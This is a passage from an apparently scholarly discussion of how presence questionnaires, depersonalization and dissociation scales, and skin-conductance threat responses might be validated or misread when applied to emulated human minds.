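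Witmer and Singer's questionnaire was the most widely used, according to the systematic review *Questionnaire measures and physiological correlates of presence* (2020). Slater objects that the questionnaire contains nothing about being there. Its items describe conditions that might produce presence, but a person can feel strongly present without them. Someone who can't get money out of a badly designed cash machine in a virtual street will give low marks for control, but may still feel entirely in the street. Involvement is no better a sign of presence, because a person can be bored in a waiting room and still feel present there.

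Low scores can mislead too. In one experiment by Slater's group, a fire broke out in a virtual bar. The graphics were the best the group had used, but the presence scores were among the lowest it had seen. The group traced the low scores to one character who kept repeating the same movements. Participants had found the events implausible, but they could express this on the questionnaire only by denying that they had felt present.

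### The real-office test

In *Using Presence Questionnaires in Reality*, Usoh, Catena and colleagues (2000) checked whether two of these questionnaires could distinguish a real room from a virtual one. Ten people searched a real office for a box, and ten others searched a virtual copy of the office. Everyone then filled in both Witmer and Singer's questionnaire and the one by Slater, Usoh and Steed, in random order.

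Usoh and colleagues called this a reality test. Nobody can be more present in an office than someone standing in it, and the headsets of 2000 were crude, so a valid questionnaire should give clearly higher scores for the real office. But the average score on Witmer and Singer's questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups, and the average on the other questionnaire was only marginally higher in the real office. Galvan Debarba, summarizing the dispute over presence questionnaires, calls the lack of a difference surprising.

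The study's small size is a weak explanation for its result. With ten people in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, but the gap between a real office and a turn-of-the-century headset should have been at least that large. A better explanation is that each person saw only one of the offices and judged it against their expectations. Someone who expects little from a headset may be impressed by it, while someone in an ordinary office has nothing to be impressed by. Döllinger and colleagues did find a difference in body ownership when they put the same people in both a real room and its replica.

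Usoh and colleagues concluded that the questionnaires may be useful when everyone experiences the same kind of environment, but probably not for comparing different kinds. Testing an emulated person would require comparing different kinds, the physical world before scanning and a simulated one afterward. Even identical scores would be weak evidence that the new world felt normal, since people once gave a crude copy of an office nearly the same score as the real office.

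### "How colorful was your day?"

Slater (2004), in *How Colorful Was Your Day?*, went further and argued that a questionnaire can create the quality it is supposed to measure. Slater invented an attribute, the colorfulness of a day, and asked 74 people about it online. Their answers did not cluster around the middle of the scale, as they might have if the idea meant nothing to them. They also rated the previous day as more colorful if they had accomplished their tasks or found the day good and pleasant, and less colorful if it had been frustrating. Presumably none of them had thought about the day's colorfulness at the time. In the same way, people in a headset might never think about "being there" until a researcher gives them a questionnaire.

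The demonstration is a little unfair, because "colorful" already has a figurative meaning and respondents could sensibly have taken it to mean a good day. It still shows that people can give orderly answers with believable correlations about a quality that played no part in their day. This weakens the case for presence from factor analysis and Cronbach's alpha, which depend entirely on how answers correlate, but it does not show that presence is imaginary. Galvan Debarba notes that Slater still accepted questionnaires for forming hypotheses, but not for testing them.

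Defenders of questionnaires reply that the alternatives are ambiguous too. Cummings and Bailenson, whose 2016 meta-analysis used only self-reports, argued that leaning, bodily arousal and performance on memory tests can all have causes other than presence. Questionnaire answers also sometimes predict behavior. In a 2016 study, virtual patients demanded antibiotics they did not need, and doctors who reported both illusions more strongly were less likely to prescribe them. Slater and colleagues accept such links as good evidence that the answers mean something.

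Another complaint is that people usually answer from memory, after leaving the virtual world. In *Using Presence Questionnaires*, Schwind, Knierim and colleagues (2019) had 36 people answer three questionnaires either inside virtual reality or outside it, and found no difference in average scores, though a later study did find one. An emulated person could answer only from inside, so this problem would at least be the same every time. But Slater's objection would apply more strongly, because testers would probably repeat their questions for months. A weekly question about whether the world feels real could itself create doubt, as Döllinger and colleagues suspected of questions about the body.

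### Counting breaks in presence

In 2000, Slater and Anthony Steed proposed recording the moments when presence fails. The method assumes that people in a good headset feel present by default. The experimenter asks them to signal whenever the feeling stops, for example because the picture stutters or they bump into a real wall. If *p*(*t*) is 1 while the person feels present and 0 while they don't, their presence over a session of length *T* is

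presence = (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) d*t*

Three 20-second breaks in a ten-minute session would give a presence score of 0.9. People with more breaks should therefore score lower on a questionnaire afterward.

Participants can notice a break in presence without having a theory of it, and signalling the break can't spoil the feeling if the feeling has already gone. But they may forget to signal, or signal because they think the experimenter expects it. Researchers have looked for breaks in heart and skin recordings instead, but these recordings introduce errors of their own.

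A break in presence originally meant becoming aware of the real room, but an emulated person would have no such room. The instruction could change to "signal when something around you seems wrong or unreal". Testers could then compare each report with the software's log of its own faults, a check that headset researchers rarely have. If a report coincided with a logged fault, engineers would know what to repair. A report with no matching fault would be more worrying, because it could mean that the log had missed a fault or that the person was beginning to experience derealization.

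The method would fail for someone whose world never felt real. Such a person would have no presence to interrupt and might report no breaks, just as the healthiest person would. The method would also measure plausibility poorly. Slater and colleagues expect place illusion to return after a break, because the sights and sounds that produced it are still there. But lost plausibility tends not to return. Once people realize that a virtual character is unaware of them, they lose interest and move on. An emulated person who realized this about a neighbor would report one break, even if the neighbor never seemed real again.

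### Matching a reference setting

The other alternative borrows from research on color. To measure a color, an experimenter shows it to people and lets them mix red, green and blue light until the mixture looks the same. Nobody has to rate how red it is. In 2010 Slater's group applied the idea to presence:

1. Participants enter a virtual scene with every feature at its best setting. They pay attention to one feeling, either of being there or of the events really happening.
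2. They practice changing the features, to learn what each one does.
3. They return to the scene with the features at low settings.
4. At certain times they may raise one feature to a higher level. Improvements have a cost, so participants have to choose what matters most.
5. They stop when the feeling matches the one they had at the start.

The features were lighting quality (three levels), field of view (two), display type (two) and virtual body (none, a still one, or one that moved with the participant), which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 possible configurations. Researchers can use many people's choices to estimate the probability of a match for each configuration. Participants matching the feeling of being there made different choices, and stopped at different configurations, from those matching the feeling that events were happening. This is better evidence that the two illusions differ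 than any pair of questionnaire scores, because participants never had to put either feeling into words.

Technically, the method would suit an emulation very well. Engineers could add taste, touch and the body's internal signals to the list of features and learn which ones are worth the computing power. But matching the best available simulation would show only that a version that needs less computing power is as good as the best one, which might itself feel unreal. Testers would want to compare the simulation with life before the scan, which the emulated person could only remember.

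Kusztor, Mulay and colleagues (2025), in *Lifting the veil*, ran a similar comparison in living people. Derealized people often describe the world as faded or foggy. In the first experiment, 200 people looked at photographs with altered color or contrast and rated how real each looked compared with everyday life. In the second, 125 people used a slider to adjust a photograph's color or contrast, from 10 to 190 percent of the original level, until it matched their everyday experience. Both experiments produced strong evidence that current symptoms of depersonalization and derealization made no difference to these judgments.

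Kusztor and colleagues conclude that the faded look probably reflects how people interpret their experience rather than a change in what they see. The participants came from the general population, so people with severe derealization might have given a different result. A change in perception might also go undetected, because someone who sees everything as faded would see the photograph as faded too. Either way, an emulated person could match their surroundings perfectly to their memories and still feel that nothing around them was real.

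A later version of the method needs no reference. A learning program proposes one change at a time, and the person accepts or rejects it based only on preference, until they reject every further change. An emulated person could use this to improve their own world, though they might well prefer a sunnier and quieter world than the one they came from. A preferred world may not feel real, so the method would be more useful for making the person comfortable than for finding out whether they are well.

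### A world with nothing outside it

Rewording can make some questionnaire items usable. The *Presence Scale* from Stanford's virtual reality laboratory, VHIL, includes a statement about being able to reach out and touch the objects in the virtual environment. Removing the word "virtual" makes it apply to any world. "It felt as if I was visiting another place" still doesn't work, because an emulated person at home is not visiting anywhere. Items about forgetting the real room fail for the same reason.

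Some definitions of presence also require two worlds. *How we experience immersive virtual environments* (2009) defines it as the successful substitution of virtual sensory data for real data. An emulation would have no real sensory data to replace, at least in the paper's sense. Slater's proviso raises a similar problem because it requires the person to know that they are not really in the place. The philosopher David Chalmers holds that virtual objects are real objects made of data. If so, an emulated person who believes they are in their kitchen is right, and the word "illusion" no longer applies.

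An emulated person's world could contain a second one. Slater and colleagues point out that people in virtual reality can read a virtual book, and an emulated person could presumably put on a virtual headset. The standard questionnaires would then work roughly as designed, with the simulated home as the real place. Testers could also repeat the real-office test by comparing an office in the person's everyday world with a copy of it in the headset. If the person felt no more present in the everyday office than in the copy, that could be a reason for concern, but only if biological people score higher for the real office than for the virtual one on the same measure.

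Waterworth and Waterworth contrast feeling present with feeling absent, as when someone is lost in thought, and this contrast needs only one world. Slater would reply that a daydreamer is still in the room, which seems right for place illusion. Absence is also too ordinary to be a warning sign. An emulated person who spent the afternoon absorbed in memories would score low on presence even though nothing was wrong with their sense of reality.

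### Presence as the ordinary sense of reality

Seth, Suzuki and Critchley (2012), in *An Interoceptive Predictive Coding Model of Conscious Presence*, describe a kind of presence that everyone is supposed to have all the time. They start from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its incoming signals and corrects itself when it is wrong. The signals that matter most here come from inside the body, such as the heartbeat. When the brain speeds up the heart, it also predicts how the faster beat will feel, and compares the two:

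error = signal received − signal predicted

A person feels present when the predictions account for the signals and leave little error. If the predictions are too imprecise, the error persists and presence weakens. On this view, presence is what *Minimal self-models and the free energy principle* calls the experience of being here and now, and it does not require a second place. *Losing Ourselves*, a later paper on depersonalization, explains that presence includes both a sense of oneself as present in the world and a sense of the world as present to oneself, so the model treats depersonalization and derealization as two aspects of the same disturbance.

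If the model is right, poor simulated signals from the heart or gut could make an emulated person feel unreal, however realistic the scenery. Headset studies provide little evidence about this danger because their participants still receive signals from their own hearts and guts.

In *Presence Is Reality*, Singleton and Fotopoulou (2026) argue that presence in virtual reality and the ordinary sense of reality come from the same mechanisms, and that disturbances of either feel the same. They cite evidence that conflicting information from different senses in virtual reality can make people feel something like derealization. They call for studies that compare the two directly, so the equivalence remains a hypothesis.

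Some findings count against treating a presence score as a reversed derealization score. *Effects of Virtual Reality Hypnosis on Pain and Anxiety in Oncology Patients*, a 2026 pilot study, found that patients who felt more present also felt more dissociated. That makes sense for visitors, who have to detach from one room to feel present in another, but norms from headset users could therefore lead to the opposite of the correct conclusion about an emulation. In the experiment with virtual hands described earlier, *The Effect of Photorealism Consistency between the Virtual Hands and Environment*, presence increased as the surroundings became more photorealistic, whereas Kusztor and colleagues found no such link between derealization and how real pictures looked.

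Researchers could find out now whether presence scales add anything to clinical ones. Gatus, Jamieson and Stevenson (2022), in *Past and Future Explanations for Depersonalization and Derealization Disorder*, discuss using virtual reality to bring on brief episodes of unreality in healthy people. Volunteers in such a study could fill in both kinds of scale, reworded for a single world, along with a measure of distress:

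distress = *a* + *b* × derealization + *c* × presence + error

If *c* is close to zero, the presence scale adds nothing to the derealization scale's prediction of distress. This is the most likely result for items about place, because almost everyone whose view moves correctly with their head should rate those items highly.

Items about plausibility are more likely to work, since they concern how the world responds to the person. Low scores would need careful interpretation, because they might be accurate. If the neighbors are scripted characters who forget every conversation, an emulated person has good reason to say that nothing there is really happening. It would be a mistake to treat that person for derealization when they need real company.

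## What would a depersonalization score mean in an emulation?

Clinical scales for depersonalization and derealization avoid one problem of presence questionnaires, because people can answer them about the only body and world they have. An emulated person could use these scales with almost no changes. But some items might be factually true of an emulated person, and agreeing with them would raise the score just as a symptom does.

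### The Cambridge scale

The Cambridge Depersonalization Scale was the most common measure of depersonalization in the 49 studies covered by *Co-occurrence of dissociation and anxiety and depressive disorders in adults*, a 2026 review. *The Cambridge Depersonalisation Scale* (Sierra and Berrios, 1996) presents it as a list of 29 strange experiences that normal people may have, such as "Parts of my body feel as if they didn't belong to me" and "I have the feeling of being outside my body". Others are about food that gives no pleasure, hands that seem to have changed size, and memories that seem to belong to someone else.

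People give two answers to each item, both about the last six months. The first is how often they have had the experience, from 0 (never) to 4 (all the time). The second is how long it usually lasts, from 1 (a few seconds) to 6 (more than a week). The score is the sum of all the answers:

total = Σ (frequency*ᵢ* + duration*ᵢ*), for *i* = 1 to 29

*The manipulation of top-down interpretation as one's symptomatic body reduces the sense*, a study that used the Japanese version, counts duration as 0 for any experience a person has never had, so totals run from 0 to 290. A total of 70 or more suggests depersonalization disorder, in which the feelings persist or recur and cause distress or impairment.

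Because the scale adds frequency to duration, people with very different experiences can get similar totals. A person who has had all 29 experiences, each rarely and for a few seconds, scores 58. A person who has only seven of them, but all the time and for weeks on end, scores 70. The second pattern is more likely in an emulation, because its unusual circumstances would be permanent. Any item that was true of emulated life would tend to score the full ten points, so seven such items would be enough to reach the cut-off.

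### How well does it work in people?

The first validation, *The Cambridge Depersonalization Scale* (2000), compared 35 patients who had depersonalization disorder with 22 who had anxiety disorders and 20 who had temporal lobe epilepsy. The scores distinguished the first group from the other two. Cronbach's alpha was 0.89, and the scores correlated at 0.80 with the depersonalization items of an older scale. A cut-off of 70 had a sensitivity of 75.7 percent (the share of people with the disorder who reached it) and a specificity of 87.2 percent (the share of people without the disorder who stayed below it).

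Two later studies tested translations. Molina Castillo, Martínez de la Iglesia and colleagues (2006), in *Adaptación y validación al castellano de la Escala de Despersonalización de Cambridge*, gave a Spanish version to patients with schizophrenia, depression or anxiety. Migliorini, Dell'Erba and colleagues (2012), in *Italian (cross cultural) adaptation and validation of the Cambridge Depersonalization Scale (CDS)*, did the same with an Italian version.

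| | Original | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 77 | 130 | 92 |
| What the scale had to detect | The disorder | Symptoms | Symptoms |
| Best cut-off | 70 | 71 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 75.7% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Specificity | 87.2% | 89.1% | 92% |
| Agreement on retesting | Unknown | Kappa 0.391 (21 people, after 7–10 days) | Correlation 0.94 (31 people, after 15 days) |

Nobody in the Spanish or Italian sample met all the criteria for the disorder. Clinicians judged only whether each patient had symptoms of depersonalization alongside another illness. The Italian figures are better than the original ones, but they are for an easier, or at least different, task. Only the original study shows how well the scale detects the disorder itself.

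The Spanish retest figure looks alarming beside the Italian one, but they are different kinds of number. The Italian correlation compares people's totals on two occasions. The Spanish figure is a kappa, which depends only on whether each person fell on the same side of the cut-off both times, with an allowance for luck:

*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) / (1 − agreement expected by luck)

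A kappa of 0.391 means that about 76 percent of people fell on the same side both times, if chance alone would put 60 percent there. Migliorini and colleagues found a kappa of 1, which is perfect agreement. Both groups were small, and the Spanish value was not significantly different from zero, so the scale's stability is hard to judge. Molina Castillo and colleagues suggest that the first interview may have relieved some patients or helped others put their experiences into words. If so, answering the questions changes later answers, which would be a problem if testers questioned an emulated person every week.

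The best cut-off also depended on the patients' other illnesses. In the Spanish study it was 58.5 for people with schizophrenia and 86 for people with depression, and no cut-off worked well for people with anxiety. The totals also correlated slightly more with a depression questionnaire (0.68) than with the depersonalization items of the older scale (0.65), so part of a high total may be low mood. An emulated person who was grieving for their old life could therefore get a high score. Nobody knows where the cut-off for emulated people should be, and 70 is not a safe guess when the best cut-off differed by almost 30 points between two groups of Spanish patients.

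### How many alarms would be true?

A positive result on a screening test means little until one knows how common the condition is. The share of alarms that are true is

true alarms = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

where *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the proportion of people who have the disorder. According to Migliorini and colleagues, depersonalization at a clinically significant level affects about 1 to 2 percent of the general population. The table applies the original scale's accuracy to 1,000 people at that rate, and to 1,000 people in a group where the disorder is far more common.

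| Out of 1,000 people | 10 have the disorder | 300 have the disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 8 | 227 |
| Missed | 2 | 73 |
| Wrongly flagged | 127 | 90 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 6% | 72% |
| Share of all-clears that are true | 99.7% | 89% |

A score of 75 is probably a false positive in the first group and probably a true positive in the second. The first column may be too pessimistic, since the specificity was measured in people with anxiety or epilepsy, and healthy people would presumably exceed the cut-off less often. Even so, Molina Castillo and colleagues and Migliorini and colleagues stress that the scale is for screening and that a diagnosis needs something more reliable.

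Nobody knows the base rate of the disorder among emulated people. A score of 75 would therefore look like confirmation to someone who expects emulation to disturb most people and like a false alarm to someone who expects it to disturb hardly anyone, and they could not use the scale to settle the disagreement. The specificity might also be much lower than in biological people. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 emulated people had the disorder, and that half of the other 700 passed the cut-off just by answering truthfully about their circumstances. The scale would then flag 227 people correctly and 350 wrongly, so only 39 percent of those flagged would have the disorder.

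### Other scales, and an interview

The older scale in these comparisons is the Dissociative Experiences Scale, which covers more kinds of dissociation. People rate how often they have each of 28 experiences, from 0 to 100 percent, and the total is the average. *Dissociation and PTSD in women with a history of childhood sexual abuse*, a 2026 study, treats an average of 30 or more as clinically significant. The scale can detect gaps in memory and unusual absorption, which the Cambridge scale mostly leaves out, but its total detects depersonalization poorly. *Tracking Potentiating States of Dissociation*, a case study that used both scales, gives each of the three subscales six items. A person who felt unreal 100 percent of the time on all six depersonalization and derealization items, but had no other symptoms, would average 600/28, or about 21, which is below the cutoff, so a tester would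 have to look at the score on that subscale.

One of its memory items is "Finding yourself in a place and having no idea how you got there". In a biological person, this may be a sign of a serious dissociative disorder. An emulated person with nothing wrong with their memory could have the same experience after a restart from a snapshot, which is a saved earlier state.

The Clinician-Administered Dissociative States Scale (CADSS) measures dissociation at the moment of testing. It has 19 self-report questions, such as "Do you feel disconnected from your own body?", and eight observer ratings, all scored from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). It can detect a change within an hour, which would make it useful right after an emulation's first start or a software update, but it can't show whether a symptom is brief or has lasted for years. The observer would need a way to watch the simulated body,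 though researchers often omit the observer ratings, as *Feature binding and detachment in psychosis*, a 2025 virtual reality study, did.

GPnotebook's *Assessing patients with depersonalisation and derealisation symptoms*, a page for doctors, describes a screen with only two questions, taken almost word for word from the Cambridge scale. People rate how often, over the past two weeks, their surroundings have felt unreal and they themselves have felt strange, as if they were not real. Each answer scores 0 to 3, and a total of 3 counts as pathological. This screen is probably the worst choice for an emulation, because a person who answered "nearly every day" to one question, meaning only that they live in a computer, would score as pathological on that answer alone.

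A structured clinical interview takes longer than a questionnaire, but the interviewer can find out what an answer means. Migliorini and colleagues describe the Structured Clinical Interview for the Depersonalization-Derealization Spectrum, which has 49 items about lifetime experiences and a retest reliability of 0.88. Interviewers can also find out whether the feelings distress the person and interfere with daily life, which none of the questionnaires records. This matters because many healthy people feel unreal now and then. GPnotebook lists tiredness, jet lag and heavy drinking among the usual triggers, and says that such episodes are only mildly distressing and pass within days. However, a lifetime interview is a poor way to track change from month to month, and most of an emulated person's lifetime would have happened before the scan.

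### Dissociation after virtual reality

These scales would be of little use in an emulation if simulated surroundings did not affect their scores. Several studies have given them to people before and after virtual reality. In a 2010 study of 30 people by Aardema and colleagues, depersonalization and derealization increased after virtual reality, especially in people who had reported more dissociation beforehand, and participants felt less present in the real world.

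*Virtual reality can induce mild and transient symptoms of depersonalization and derealization* (Dolan, 2022) describes a stronger test by Peckmann and colleagues. They randomly assigned 80 healthy people to play the fantasy game Skyrim for half an hour, either in a headset or on an ordinary computer screen. Everyone completed a version of the Cambridge scale about their current state just before playing, just after, a day later and a week later. Scores rose in both groups, but more in the headset group. The symptoms were mild, never reached a clinical level, and showed up only directly after playing. The rise in the screen group shows that some of the increase comes from gaming, or from answering the same odd questions twice, and not from the headset.

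van Heugten-van der Kloet, Cosgrave and colleagues (2018), in *Out-of-body experience in virtual reality induces acute dissociation*, tried to produce depersonalization on purpose. Visitors to a science museum sat wearing a headset that showed the view from a camera three meters in front of them, so that they saw themselves from outside. An experimenter looked into the camera and spoke to them, touched the air below it while a colleague touched their real shoulder, and threw a ball at it for them to catch. The session lasted at most five minutes. The average answer on the CADSS rose from 0.19 to 0.65, which is more than triple but still closer to "not at all" than to the middle of the scale. The study had no comparison group and no later follow-up, and its authors admit that participants could easily have guessed what they were supposed to feel.

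The score also doesn't distinguish feelings of detachment from accurate descriptions of the equipment. One CADSS question is about seeing things as if through a tunnel or "a wide-angle photographic lens". All 25 participants answered 0 before the session, and the average afterward was 0.52, but the camera they had been looking through did have a wide-angle lens. Another question is about looking at things from outside one's body, and the average rose from 0.08 to 0.84 after a session in which participants had been doing that. Some of them may well have felt detached from themselves, while others may have been reporting what the equipment showed them.

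Long-term use seems to be less of a worry, at least for people who keep it up. *Experiences of Depersonalization/Derealization Among Users of Virtual Reality Applications* (Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann, 2023) surveyed 754 users and found no linear relationship between symptoms and time spent in virtual reality over the previous six months. Symptoms were more common among newer users and those who had longer sessions. Experienced users may have adapted, or people who felt unwell may have stopped using their headsets and so not been surveyed. People who felt more embodied in their avatars also reported more symptoms. One would hope that an emulated person who felt more embodied would have fewer symptoms, and the relationship may differ because a headset user has another body to return to.

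*Body-technology interfaces*, a 2026 paper, proposes a condition called virtual depersonalization disorder, in which someone's physical body keeps feeling less real than the avatar they have been using. It is not an established diagnosis. An emulated person could not have it in this form, though a person who regularly swapped one simulated body for a better one might develop something similar.

The studies show that the scales respond to simulated surroundings and that the effects are small and brief. They show much less about living in a simulation, because participants spent only minutes in one. The scores that rose in Peckmann's study measured how participants felt about the ordinary world after returning from a virtual one. An emulated person might never have that feeling, or might have a version of it that does not wear off after a day because there is nothing to readjust to.

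### True statements that count as symptoms

The participants who described a camera lens illustrate a mild form of a problem that would affect much of the Cambridge scale. Several experiences it lists could have an innocent explanation in an emulation but would rarely have one in a biological person.

| Content of the item | Innocent explanation in an emulation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling as if one were not real | The person has thought about it and believes that emulated people are not real | Ask what it feels like, apart from what they believe |
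| Surroundings feel unreal, as if behind a veil | The person means that the surroundings are simulated | The same |
| Feeling detached from memories, as if one had not been involved | The person believes that the events happened to the original and not to them | Ask about memories from after the scan |
| Taste and smell no longer give pleasure or disgust | The simulated senses are crude or missing | Inspect the signals that reach the brain model |
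| Hunger and thirst have gone | The body simulation does not produce them | The same |
| Not properly feeling the objects one touches | Simulated touch updates too slowly or too coarsely | The same |
| Something done this morning seems to have happened weeks ago | The emulation runs much faster than the outside world | Ask about events inside the simulation only |

Together, these explanations could easily produce a score high enough for a diagnosis. Take an emulated person in good mental health whose body is adequate, in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, but not convincing. Food has no flavor, nothing smells, hunger never comes and objects feel wrong in the hand. The scale has separate items for taste and smell, so these experiences match four items, and because they are constant, they score 40 points. After reading some philosophy, the person also thinks that neither they nor their surroundings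 are real, and that their childhood happened to someone else. If they answer those three items according to their beliefs, they get another 30 points and reach the cut-off of 70.

The 30 points for beliefs may need no response, but the 40 points for the senses reflect faults in the body simulation that engineers could address one by one. Those faults could also turn into symptoms if weak signals from inside the body make people feel unreal.

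Some items keep most of their meaning because being emulated does not imply the experiences they describe. These include losing all affection for family and friends "out of the blue", weeping without feeling anything, and feeling that a pain is somebody else's. Another is not being frightened by frightening things. This item matches the blunted bodily responses that depersonalized people tend to show, although someone who knew that their simulated body could not be killed would have good reason to be calm. A tester could score these items separately and trust them more. The published cut-off would not apply to the shorter scale, and researchers would first have to check in biological people that the remaining items still identify the disorder.

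### Feeling unreal and believing it

Psychiatrists diagnose depersonalization disorder only if the person's reality testing is intact, meaning that they know the unreality is just a feeling. Marloth, Deane-Drummond and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipation and prevention of real risks of virtual environments in psychiatry*, use this criterion to distinguish derealization from a blurring of the boundary between real and virtual, which they expect mainly in psychosis and dementia. A patient with derealization might say that a shop looks like cardboard while knowing that it is brick.

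A clinician assessing an emulated person would have to change what counts as a correct belief. If a biological patient insists that the street is computer-generated and that technicians can read and alter their thoughts, a psychiatrist will suspect a delusion, but an emulated patient could be right about both. The clinician would worry more about an emulated patient who had seen the evidence and still insisted that they were in their old body on their old street. Reality testing would then be intact if a person's beliefs about their situation fit the evidence they have. But philosophers disagree about whether simulated things should be called real, so neither answer to that question can be a sign of illness.

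The simplest way for a clinician to still look for the feeling is to split each item in two and ask the person separately whether it is true and whether it feels true. Some people would find this hard. In the Italian study, patients with schizophrenia scored highest, and Migliorini and colleagues report that some researchers attribute this to trouble with the words "as if", which produces false positives. An emulated person might have a better reason to ignore those words, having decided that they no longer apply.

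A clinician could also look at how the unreality behaves:

- A belief should hardly change between a good day and a bad one, whereas the feeling often gets worse with tiredness, stress or panic. This works in one direction only, because in some patients the feeling never lets up.
- A belief should respond to argument. If a persuasive friend convinced the person that simulated streets are real, the belief would go. A feeling of unreality would stay, as it does in biological patients, who already believe that the street is real.
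- A belief about simulation applies equally to everything simulated. If the kitchen feels solid and the garden feels like a stage set, the belief can't explain the difference, though a fault in the garden might.

Distress alone doesn't show whether an emulated person has depersonalization disorder. GPnotebook describes the disorder as moderately to severely distressing, but a true belief could also make a person miserable, for example the belief that everyone they loved now thinks of them as a machine. They would need support in either case, but the cause affects what kind of support they need and whether anyone should look for a fault in the emulation.

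Doubting that one is real and feeling unreal may also become harder to separate over time. Someone who spends every evening wondering whether they are real could end up feeling unreal, and someone who already feels unreal will probably find arguments that they are unreal more convincing. So a clinician should not dismiss a high score just because the person can defend each answer.

Researchers could test much of this on biological people, since some of them can also give true answers that score as symptoms. People who have lost their sense of smell can truthfully agree that smells no longer please or disgust them. Amputees could say that part of their body does not feel like theirs and mean the prosthesis. Some people sincerely think that we all live in a computer simulation. If healthy members of these groups scored higher only on the matching items, the difference would show how many points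 a true statement adds. Giving them the split items too would show whether splitting removes those points.

### Six months by which clock?

The Cambridge scale covers the last six months, which is ambiguous for a mind that does not run at normal speed. If an emulation runs at *k*(*t*) times real time, the time its owner lives through between two dates is

lived time = ∫ *k*(*t*) d*t*

with *k* = 0 while the emulation is switched off. At a steady ten times real time, six calendar months contain five years of life, and six months of life take 18 days. Slow emulations have the reverse problem. At the speed of the human-scale brain model described earlier, 65 to 119 times slower than real time, a person would need between 32 and 60 years to live through the scale's six months.

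Lived time is the better choice for the questionnaire. An episode of unreality that lasts a week for the person is a week of suffering, even if only hours pass outside. Lived time also keeps the demands on memory the same as for the people on whom researchers validated the scale. The form would have to state which clock to use, because "more than a week" earns the most points for duration and a fast emulation could reach it in minutes of outside time. The frequency answers cause less trouble, since "often" and "all the time" describe a share of the person's life at any speed.

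Clinicians would have to plan by both outside time and the emulated person's own time. For a person running at ten times real time, appointments a week apart on the outside calendar would be ten weeks apart. GPnotebook recommends monthly monitoring for patients who have both an anxiety disorder and symptoms of unreality, and a month for this person would pass in about three days of outside time.

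Running an emulation faster than real time also makes more statements that count as symptoms literally true. The CADSS begins with "Do things seem to be moving in slow motion?", and a fast emulation watching live video of the outside world could accurately answer yes. At a hundred times real time, an email the emulation sent three hours ago by the outside clock would be more than twelve days old to the emulation, who could truthfully agree that this morning's business seems long past. Testers could avoid most of this by running the emulation at normal speed for a while before giving the scales, and by asking only about events inside the simulation.

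During the first six months of lived time, the window would also include time before the scan, so one score would combine experiences from before and after it. A shorter window would fix that. *Tracking Potentiating States of Dissociation* cut it to one month, but also replaced the total with average ratings, so its scores can't be compared with the cut-off of 70. Even if testers kept the total, rare experiences would have less time to occur in a shorter window, so some people would score below 70 without being any better. Until researchers set new cut-offs for one month, testers could use the CADSS in the first weeks and the full Cambridge scale later.

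## What does a bodily response to a threatened virtual body show?

If a knife comes toward a virtual hand and the person watching starts to sweat slightly, some part of their brain has apparently treated the hand as worth protecting. Psychologists have used this reaction for more than twenty years as evidence that people feel an artificial body is their own. It seems to avoid a difficulty with questionnaires and clinical scales, which depend on self-reports that may be hard to trust or interpret when they come from an emulated person. However, an emulated person could sweat only if a programmer had included sweat glands in their simulated body.

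### From the knife to the sweat

The reaction takes a few seconds and has five steps:

1. The person sees a knife approach a body that appears where they expect their own to be.
2. Brain areas involved in fear and the expectation of pain become more active, among them the amygdala, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex.
3. These areas act through the brainstem and spinal cord on the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body to fight or flee.
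4. Sympathetic nerves make the sweat glands in the palms and fingers release sweat.
5. Sweat conducts electricity, so a small current passes more easily between two electrodes on the fingers. The rise begins one to three seconds after the threat and usually peaks within about five.

Researchers usually score the size of the rise:

response = peak conductance − conductance just before the rise

Only the second step involves ownership. A loud noise, a hard sum or a deep breath can also set off the later steps. *Measuring embodiment*, a 2022 review of methods for artificial limbs, states the assumption behind the test, which is that people react more strongly to a threat against a hand that feels like theirs than against one that doesn't. Experimenters therefore need a comparison in which the threat is the same but the feeling of ownership is weaker.

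### The founding experiments

Armel and Ramachandran (2003), in *Projecting sensations to external objects*, set up the rubber hand illusion and then appeared to injure the rubber hand. Participants showed a strong skin conductance response, although nothing had happened to their real hands. The response was much weaker when the touches on the real and rubber hands had been out of sync. The experiment also worked with a table in place of the rubber hand. People felt the touches as coming from the table's surface, and they sweated when it was "injured".

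In 2007 Henrik Ehrsson extended the method to the whole body. Participants wore a headset connected to cameras behind them, so they saw their own backs. He prodded their chests while making the same movement below the cameras, which made them feel they were sitting behind their own bodies. Then he swung a hammer at the empty space below the cameras. Participants sweated more if the prods they felt had matched the ones they saw.

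*If I Were You* (Petkova and Ehrsson, 2008) added better controls. Participants looked down and saw a mannequin's body in place of their own. An experimenter stroked the mannequin's abdomen and the participant's for a minute, either in sync or out of sync, and then slid a knife across the mannequin as if cutting it open. Ten people responded more to the knife after synchronized strokes than after unsynchronized ones. They also responded more to the knife than to a spoon of the same size, so an object coming close could not alone explain the response.

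In further experiments, stroking only the mannequin's hands was enough to raise the response to a knife at its abdomen, which suggests that people felt the whole body was their own. A green box the same size as the mannequin produced no such effect. Petkova and Ehrsson used the box to test whether people simply learn to expect a touch whenever they see one and so brace themselves for the knife, which would have happened with the box too.

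In the last experiment, twenty people shook the experimenter's hand while seeing through cameras on the experimenter's head, so they saw themselves from the front. When participant and experimenter squeezed hands in time, participants sweated more if the knife approached the experimenter's wrist than if it approached their own, which they could see and recognize.

The groups in these experiments were small. Petkova and Ehrsson also excluded anyone who failed to respond in more than two-thirds of trials. Excluding them makes sense for studying how ownership works in people who do respond, but it hides how often the test would fail.

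### How reliable is the effect?

Several later experiments compared synchronous and asynchronous touch. *The Illusion of Owning a Third Arm* (2011) describes one where people accepted a rubber hand as an extra hand without disowning their real one. O'Kane and Ehrsson (2021), in *The contribution of stimulating multiple body parts simultaneously to the illusion*, varied how many parts of a mannequin the experimenter touched. Ohata and Ehrsson, in *Bodily illusion enhances subjective fear of safety-margin violations surrounding the bodily self* (2025), replaced the knife with virtual spiders that appeared close to the mannequin or farther away. *Configuration coherence determines full-body ownership and associated threat-evoked autonomic responses*, a 2026 conference poster from the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, compares a normal body with one whose parts were scrambled.

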